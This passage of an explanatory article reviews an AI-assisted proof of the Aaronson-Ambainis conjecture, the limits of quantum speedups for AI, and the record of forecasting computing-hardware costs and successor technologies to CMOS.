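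The obvious control is a classical module with the same number of parameters, trained on the same text. Parker mentions no such test, and without one the improvement could come from the extra training alone. She also says that classical chips can't directly imitate the module's operations, which change the direction of a vector (a list of numbers) but not its length. But an ordinary chip can easily perform small operations of this kind. A length-preserving matrix with 110 rows and columns can have 5,995 adjustable parameters, and multiplying a vector by it takes about 24,000 FLOP. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026), the team's own paper, cites an earlier method for training such matrices in ordinary neural networks. The experiment is evidence that current quantum hardware can take part in running a language model, but not that quantum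 operations improve the model more than classical ones would.

### The proof that speedups need structure

Shor's algorithm exploits a repeating pattern, and Tang's exploits low rank. Theorists had long suspected that exponential quantum speedups always depend on special structure in the input. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that would make this precise for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Turturean (2026) announced in November that the conjecture is true, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

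The result concerns the number of queries, or times an algorithm reads its input. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box, while a quantum query can act on many at once but doesn't reveal all their contents.

If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability p of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits with a degree of at most 2T. The influence of bit i is the average of

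(p(X) − p(Xⁱ))²

over random inputs X, where Xⁱ is X with bit i flipped. Turturean proved that some bit always has an influence of at least

c × V^(5/2) / d⁶,

where V is the variance of p over random inputs, d is its degree and c is a constant. If the answer varies much from input to input, and the algorithm makes few queries, then at least one bit must matter a good deal. It is possible for an answer to depend delicately on every bit, as when the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. But that polynomial has degree n, so even a quantum computer needs at least n/2 queries.

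The theorem gives a classical computer a way to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts the value into the polynomial and looks for the most influential bit in what remains. When no bit has much influence left, p is nearly constant and the computer reports its average. Turturean shows that this takes at most

(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴δ⁸)

queries, where ε is the permitted error and δ the fraction of inputs on which the method may fail. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is more than 10³⁴, so nobody would use this as a practical algorithm. The point is that it grows as a fixed power of T, and an exponential advantage in queries is therefore impossible on most random inputs.

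*A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) soon lowered the power from eight to six for an equivalent form of the problem. Doubling the number of quantum queries now multiplies the limit by 64 instead of 256. Both results still allow a large polynomial speedup.

An unreleased Anthropic model produced the mathematics in a research system that Turturean had built at the start-up Physical Superintelligence. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step, accepted the proof's main theorem, and according to Infobae, two independent versions of the checker repeated the verification. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, and as of 7 November the paper had not been peer reviewed.

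Specialists have also studied the proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, worked through the argument and wrote a simpler version with a weaker bound. Huffstutler and colleagues had tried for four months to prove the conjecture with help from ChatGPT but lacked one inequality. They took a special case of that inequality from Turturean, reproved it and completed their own proof. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because of the Lean check and the experts who had read it. A 2019 attempt to prove the conjecture had to be withdrawn, but an error in the new proof's central theorem now seems very unlikely.

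Aaronson said the result rules out only a type of speedup he already thought didn't exist, in reply to readers who took it as the end of quantum computing's promise. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, which relies on a repeating pattern that almost no random input has. Nor does it affect simulating molecules, which usually doesn't involve queries of this kind. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Algorithms Conquer a New Kind of Problem* (2022) describes a search problem in which a quantum computer has an exponential advantage even with a random input. In this problem, which Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found, the computer must find an input that produces a given jumbled output, and many different answers are acceptable.

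Training data aren't random either, or there would be nothing to learn from them. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) extends the question to bits that are more often 0 than 1, or the reverse, and Turturean's proof settles those cases too. But the bits in a photograph or a sentence depend on one another in complicated ways, so the theorem doesn't exclude an exponential speedup in machine learning. Anyone who claims one for yes-or-no classification has to identify the structure that makes it possible and, since Tang's work, show that a classical algorithm can't exploit the same structure.

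### Which parts of AI could benefit

None of these algorithms speeds up the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the arithmetic in training and running a neural network. The product of two matrices is a table of numbers, and a quantum computer needs many measurements to read it out. At the speed Meta achieved, an H100 does the arithmetic for one 16,384-input unit of Llama 3 405B in about 80 trillionths of a second. A single gate on the quantum computer that Hoefler and his colleagues imagined takes 10 microseconds, more than 100,000 times as long.

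Grover's algorithm could in principle help developers choose a model's settings, such as the number of layers. But checking one setting usually requires training a network, and the break-even time grows with the length of the check. Even if a check only required passing one token through Llama 3 405B once, the break-even time against one A100 would be about 50 billion years.

Checks take less computation when an AI system is looking for a mathematical proof or a program that passes a test. Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000 rounds to search a trillion candidates. A model that finds the answer within its first 785,000 guesses needs no more checks than the quantum computer, and each of its checks is far faster. Quantum search therefore becomes less useful as models get better at guessing.

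Quantum computers have more to offer as a source of data. Spiropulu and Neven (2026) argue that AI with access to quantum hardware will have abilities that purely classical AI can't reach. Hartmut Neven founded Google Quantum AI, so he has an interest in the claim, but there is a good argument for one version of it. AI models learned to predict protein structures because biologists had already measured many of them. There are far too few accurate examples of how electrons behave in complicated molecules and materials for a model to learn from. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* suggests that quantum computers may be the only feasible way to produce enough of them. A neural network on ordinary chips could then learn from a limited number of quantum simulations and make predictions about other molecules with much less computation.

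Nobody has yet shown that this works better than training on approximate classical simulations, which are also improving. Exame cites an estimate by Google and the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim that simulating one of the enzymes that break down medicines would take a few million physical qubits, tens of thousands of times as many as Helios has.

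## How forecasters have treated unknown future hardware since 2008

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil each extrapolated from the record of past computers, but none of them measured how wrong such extrapolations usually are. Economists and physicists began measuring these errors in about 2007, using cost records for computers and dozens of other products. Their results reasonably support forecasts of computing power a few years ahead, but give much less support to forecasts several decades ahead. Some AI forecasters now assume that hardware progress will slow. Others look only a few years ahead, before silicon chips are likely to reach their limits.

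### A century and a half of computing costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared 253 computing devices, the latest from 2006, with a clerk using pencil and paper. He set the speed of manual calculation at 1, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80 seconds. He then estimated each machine's speed on this scale and the cost of a calculation on it, including interest and running costs. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

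Most of that fall came after a sharp break in the trend, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944. The table gives the doubling times his regression implies and the technologies that entered computers in each period.

| Period | New technology | Years for price-performance to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1945 | electromechanical machines, relays, first vacuum tubes | more than 100 |
| 1945 to 1955 | none | 1.5 |
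| 1955 to 1965 | transistors | 1.6 |
| 1965 to 1975 | microprocessors | 1.9 |
| 1975 to 1985 | none | 3.2 |
| 1985 to 1995 | none | 0.9 |
| 1995 to 2006 | none | 1.1 |

The trend argument held that price-performance had grown exponentially since about 1900. Kurzweil's curve has it doubling every four years at that date, whereas Nordhaus found hardly any growth before electronic computers appeared. (A cruder comparison of typical machines gives 1 to 5 per cent a year, and the early data are poor.)

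The table is mixed evidence for Kurzweil's theory that new technologies keep growth going. Costs kept falling through the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, which supports the theory. But the transistor brought no visible acceleration, and growth slowed after the microprocessor arrived, for reasons Nordhaus could not identify. The fastest decade of growth came from better microprocessors, with no new kind of switch.

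Even a ten-year extrapolation could be badly wrong. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous decade's trend would have expected price-performance to rise about ninefold by 1995, but according to Nordhaus's regression it rose about 1,700-fold.

### Trends in other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, asked whether other technologies are as predictable as computers. They collected 62 cost records, each 10 to 39 years long, for products including beer, aluminium, solar panels and memory chips. For each past year, they fitted several formulas to the earlier data and compared the predictions with the costs that followed, a method called hindcasting.

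One formula was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time t:

cost = B·e^(−mt).

Another was Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft. In this law, cost depends on x, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B·x^(−w).

The other letters are constants that differ between products. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which explains the similarity. If total production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is little extra reason to trust a forecast.

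Whether Moore's law or Wright's law is right matters much more for a successor to silicon than for silicon chips, whose output has grown for decades. Under Moore's law a new device gets cheaper as the years pass, but under Wright's law somebody has to keep buying it. In many industries each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about a fifth. At that rate, making a device 1,000 times cheaper takes 31 doublings, or about two billion times the initial output. Few companies would finance that without customers along the way. Transistors were sold for hearing aids and radios, and solar cells for satellites, but Intel's 3D XPoint memory had too few customers.

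### How forecast errors grow

Two members of this research community then worked out how much confidence a trend deserves. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes chips 20 per cent more expensive than expected, later forecasts start from the higher price instead of returning to the old trend line.

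A forecaster who has m years of past changes can estimate μ from their average and project it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is then

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The term τ represents the new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term τ²/m arises because the forecaster's estimate of μ is slightly wrong, and that error repeats every year.

With 30 years of data, the part in brackets is 5.8 for a five-year forecast and 33.3 for a twenty-year one. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.4 times as large at twenty years as at five. Because these are errors in a logarithm, a forecaster who is typically wrong by a factor of 2 after five years will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5 after twenty. Shocks in one year also tend to carry over into the next, and allowing for this raises the ratio to about 2.5.

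Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to twenty years. The errors grew much as the formula predicts. At horizons beyond eleven years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this.

The model can now be checked against later solar panel prices. From a 2013 price of 82 cents per watt, its central forecast for 2024 was about 27 cents. The actual price was about 10 cents, or 7 cents in 2013 money. That was far below the central forecast but just inside the model's 95 per cent range, which went down to about 6 cents, so the stated uncertainty was about right.

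Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. That makes sense for forecasting a technology already known to be improving, but it leaves open whether a laboratory device will ever start to improve. Only four of the remaining 53 series concern computer hardware or related components, and the transistor series covers 38 years of silicon chips. None of these four series shows what happens when a new kind of switch replaces silicon.

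Still, the model gives a rough idea of the uncertainty about AI hardware if past trends continue. Suppose price-performance doubles every two and a half years, Epoch AI's long-run average, and the forecaster has twenty years of data. Farmer and Lafond also found that costs fluctuate more in technologies that improve faster, and their fitted line gives K = 0.23 for this rate. Starting from 2026, their formula with correlated shocks then gives these results:

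| | 2032 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast for the gain | 5 times | 780 times |
| Range with about a two-thirds chance of containing the result | 2 to 12 times | 80 to 7,500 times |

The 2032 range is narrow enough for planning. The top of the 2050 range is more than 90 times the bottom, even before considering whether silicon can improve that much.

### What forecasts of AI assume

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) gave one of the more cautious accounts of future hardware in *Intelligence Explosion*. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They noted that experts disagreed about how long Moore's law would last, and claimed only that hardware would be far more powerful in a few decades, even if growth was slower than exponential. They thought quantum computers might arrive in the same period, but that their contribution to AI was hard to predict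 because it depended on new algorithms as well as new machines. This was a much weaker assumption than Kurzweil's, and it has held up better.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report estimating how much computation it might take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy, and when a developer could afford it. Her model included rising budgets and better algorithms, and it used an S-curve for hardware instead of Kurzweil's accelerating curve. She assumed that computation per dollar would double about every two and a half years, then level off towards 2100 at between one million and ten million times its 2020 level.

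Cotra's ceiling was a judgement about the distant future and did not depend on a particular device. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI modelled how far CMOS GPUs could improve before their transistors could shrink no further. They predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reached the bottom of that range in January 2025. The forecast allows for another tenfold increase, and it excludes gains from using more chips or lower precision.

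In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the limit on the energy efficiency of CMOS processors. They added up the energy a processor must use to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the energy it loses to leakage. Their central estimate was a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, which they called roughly 200 times better than existing processors. It is about 500 times better than the B200's theoretical peak, a modest discrepancy for a calculation with so many uncertain inputs.

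A limit on energy efficiency also limits how far the price of computation can fall, because electricity costs money. An H100 costs $34,000 to buy and uses about $1,700 of electricity over four years at full power, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chips were free and energy efficiency improved 200-fold, the total cost of a calculation would fall about 4,000-fold. With a 500-fold improvement, it would fall about 10,000-fold.

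Cotra's ceiling is therefore beyond what CMOS could provide, unless electricity also became much cheaper. But her forecast doesn't require hardware near that ceiling for several decades. Doubling every two and a half years gives a 256-fold gain between 2020 and 2040 and about 4,000-fold by 2050, before any levelling off. In 2022 she moved her central date for transformative AI from around 2050 to about 2040. The gain by 2040 doesn't require a successor to CMOS, though the gain by 2050 would be close to the limit of CMOS.

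Forecasts that look only a few years ahead avoid the problem of unknown hardware. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as large as Llama 3 405B's, would be feasible by 2030. The main constraints it examined were electricity, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays between chips. All the necessary hardware could come from improved versions of existing products.

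In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil extends his price-performance chart to 2023 and keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He still expects new approaches, such as nanomaterials and three-dimensional computing, to continue the trend when conventional chips can't. The 2029 date is too close to depend on this. The 2045 date comes with a much larger increase in computing power, for which he needs the successor to conventional chips that he was already predicting in 2001.

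*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in 2025 by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within ten years. A companion paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill describes how such AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and building more chip factories. They suggest that all three together might raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Better software and more chips would supply much of this, but the full increase would also require hardware well beyond CMOS. In this account, advanced AI comes first and helps invent the new hardware.

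The 2026 forecasts don't make AI's growth depend on a successor to ordinary chips either. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the LessWrong post that estimated the size of a recent training run, covers only the next five years. The quantum computers that IBM and Quantinuum plan for 2029 would be far too small to take over AI's arithmetic. Spiropulu and Neven describe an AI with access to quantum hardware, but that AI could run on ordinary chips.

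### From first demonstration to wide use

A forecast that does rely on new hardware has to allow time for manufacturers to develop it. The table shows how long this took for six technologies that succeeded. The dates mark the first working demonstration and the first substantial use in computers or their chips.

| Technology | Demonstrated | In use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | 1953 to 1956 | 6 to 9 |
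| CMOS circuits | 1963 | about 1985, in leading microprocessors | 22 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Vertically stacked flash memory | 2007 | 2013 | 6 |

The transistor dates come from Nordhaus. A FinFET is a silicon transistor whose channel stands up like a fin, so the gate can touch it on three sides and reduce leakage. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints circuits with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used.

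The median lead time is about 22 years. Some of these figures depend on what counts as the first demonstration. The FinFET took only 13 years if counted from the version a Berkeley group built in 1999. A bigger problem is that the table includes only successes. IBM spent more than a decade on computers with superconducting switches before cancelling its main programme in 1983, and a device like that has no lead time to include.

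The transistor was the only one of the six to replace a fundamentally different kind of switch in computers, and it was among the fastest. Its speed may not be a good guide to how quickly silicon could be replaced, because electronic computers were new in 1947 and designers could wire in transistors one at a time. A successor today would have to work in the billions from the start and compete with an industry that has been improving silicon for more than sixty years. Stacked flash was equally fast because it used familiar materials and much of the existing factory equipment.

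A forecast for 2032 is not credible if it depends on nanotube processors or any other replacement for CMOS, because only six years are left. Intel began mass-producing its version of the FinFET nine years after announcing it in 2002, and chip makers first used extreme-ultraviolet machines in volume 13 years after ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006. Nanotube transistors date from 1998, so by 2032 they will be as old as gate-all-around transistors were when they entered production, but they are still too early in development to be ready by then. No leading manufacturer has announced a date for mass-producing nanotube processors, and the largest one that researchers have built has about 14,000 transistors.

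2050 is 24 years from 2026, slightly more than the median lead time, so a device first demonstrated in 2026 could be in wide use by 2050. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the eventual successor is already on anyone's list of candidates.

Farmer and Lafond also give a way to estimate when a new technology will become cheaper than an old one. On average, the gap between the logarithms of the two technologies' costs shrinks each year by the difference in their rates of improvement, while random shocks widen the range of possible dates. In their example, solar panels start out three times as expensive as a rival whose price stays flat. Solar costs fall by 10 per cent a year, so they are expected to match the rival's after ln(3)/0.10, or 11 years.

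Suppose a successor to silicon started in 2026 at 1,000 times silicon's cost per operation. Its cost then fell by 50 per cent a year in logarithmic terms, as transistor costs did in Farmer and Lafond's data, while silicon's continued to fall by 28 per cent. The gap would close in about 31 years, around 2057. With the random shocks included, the new device would have about a one-in-three chance of being cheaper by 2050 and almost none by 2032. If it started a million times more expensive, its chance by 2050 would be about one in 200. The date depends heavily on how long silicon keeps improving. If silicon stopped improving in 2026, the device that started 1,000 times more expensive would catch up in about 14 years.

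This calculation assumes that the new device is already on sale and will improve as fast as the transistor, which had one of the best records in the sample.

### Growth, a successor and a named candidate

Kurzweil's version of the trend argument claims that computing power per dollar will keep growing, that a new technology will drive the growth once silicon reaches its limits, and that three-dimensional molecular circuits will be that technology. Each claim could be true while the next is false, so evidence for growth is not necessarily evidence for molecular circuits.

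The case for continued growth is good because growth has several sources besides smaller transistors and continued when clock speeds stalled. The expected gain of about fivefold by 2032 is also far below Epoch AI's estimated limit for CMOS.

However, some of these sources of growth are running out. Number formats can't shrink much below 4 bits, and a faster chip design can be introduced only once. Nordhaus's data show that growth in price-performance can slow for a decade without anyone knowing why. By 2050, physical limits matter too. The central forecast of a 780-fold gain is below the 4,000-fold limit implied by electricity costs, but the top of the forecast range is above it. It is therefore much safer to assume that growth will continue until 2032 than that it will continue at the same rate until 2050.

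DNA sequencing is the one excellent precedent in Farmer and Lafond's data for the claim that a successor will drive growth. The cost of sequencing a human genome was falling steadily until laboratories switched from the Sanger method to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. Between late 2007 and late 2008, the cost fell from about $7 million to about $350,000. Forecasters who extrapolated the old trend would have been far too pessimistic. Of the 53 technologies in the data, DNA sequencing had both the fastest average improvement and the largest random variation.

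Something similar is also physically possible in computing, since even the best CMOS chips are far from the ultimate limits. If growth continues for long enough, it will need another technology, but that technology may not arrive in time. Growth could slow or stop, as it did for the speed of airliners. The new sequencing machines were also easier to adopt than a successor to silicon would be. Laboratories could buy a few machines and save money immediately, whereas a new kind of chip needs factories, design software and programs before it can compete.

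AI might shorten the wait for new hardware. *New report*, which introduces Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as how much more intelligence comes from reinvesting computing power and better algorithms in further improvements. One of its examples is Moore's law. Human researchers made the past improvements in chips while their brains stayed the same. If AI did the research, each generation of chips could provide more and faster researchers to design the next.

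The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, asks whether machines designing other machines would be a radical shift. Chip makers have used software to lay out and check circuits for decades, and no human team could design a modern processor without it. This automation is already part of the historical trend, so adding more of it needn't speed the trend up. The reply is that existing software carries out tasks that people choose, while an AI doing research could also decide what to try next.

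How much time AI could save depends on what researchers spend the time on. Suppose a fraction f of a technology's lead time goes on thinking, designing and analysing, and AI makes this part s times as fast. If the original lead time is L, the new one is

L(1 − f + f/s).

Making thinking ten times faster would cut a lead time of 23 years, like the FinFET's, to about 13 years if thinking takes up half of that time and to about 4 years if it takes up nine-tenths. In the first case, even infinitely fast thinking would leave more than 11 years. A device demonstrated in 2026 could therefore reach the market by 2032 only if thinking accounts for most of the delay.

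Extreme-ultraviolet lithography suggests that developing new hardware often requires slow construction and testing. Engineers had to make a light source powerful enough for a factory, mirrors smooth to a fraction of a nanometre and chemicals that responded properly to the light. They learned much of this by building equipment and finding out how it failed. A wafer also takes about three months to pass through an advanced chip factory, so a team that needs each result before planning the next experiment can try only about four full versions a year. AI could help by running more experiments in parallel and using simulations to avoid bad ones, but neither would remove the wait for construction and testing.

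Research also becomes less productive over time. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, or about 14 per cent more for each doubling. If AI multiplied the effort by ten, progress might at first be ten times as fast, and the advantage would last for about 17 doublings. But a 200-fold improvement in CMOS is fewer than eight doublings. Fast AI researchers could therefore reach silicon's limits before diminishing returns stopped them, so a successor matters more if AI progress is rapid.

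This is a reason to think a successor might arrive sooner than past lead times suggest. But the AI systems doing the research would first have to run on existing chips, so it isn't a reason to use the successor to predict when AI will become that capable.

Forecasts that named specific technologies have the worst record. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) examined 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* selected between 2001 and 2005. By about 2015, only four had annual sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Seven were too vague to assess. Nanowires, quantum wires and universal memory all had sales below $100 million. The magazine's main example of universal memory was Nantero's nanotube chip.

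Funk argues that the magazine and its academic advisers paid too much attention to new science. He points out that smartphones, cloud computing and tablet computers weren't on the list, although each became a huge market. They became practical as ordinary processors, memory and internet connections improved.

Ten to fifteen years may be too short to judge a technology fairly, given the lead times above. Natural language processing, one of the choices for 2001, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's table, years before large language models made it far more valuable. Sales are also an imperfect measure of whether a device could replace silicon. Even so, a success rate of one in ten is a reason for caution, and taking over nearly all of AI's computation is much harder than reaching $10 billion in sales.

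The best argument for naming a candidate today is that the industry has narrowed the choice. In 2022 imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the leading chip makers, published a roadmap that introduced transistors with atom-thin channels around 2036. Laboratories have already built processors from such materials, and the date leaves a realistic amount of time for development. But the plan keeps the transistor and the complementary circuits of CMOS, and changes the material the current flows through. Chip makers can adopt a new material far more easily than a new way of computing, which makes this the most plausible candidate, but also the one that least deserves to be called a successor to CMOS.
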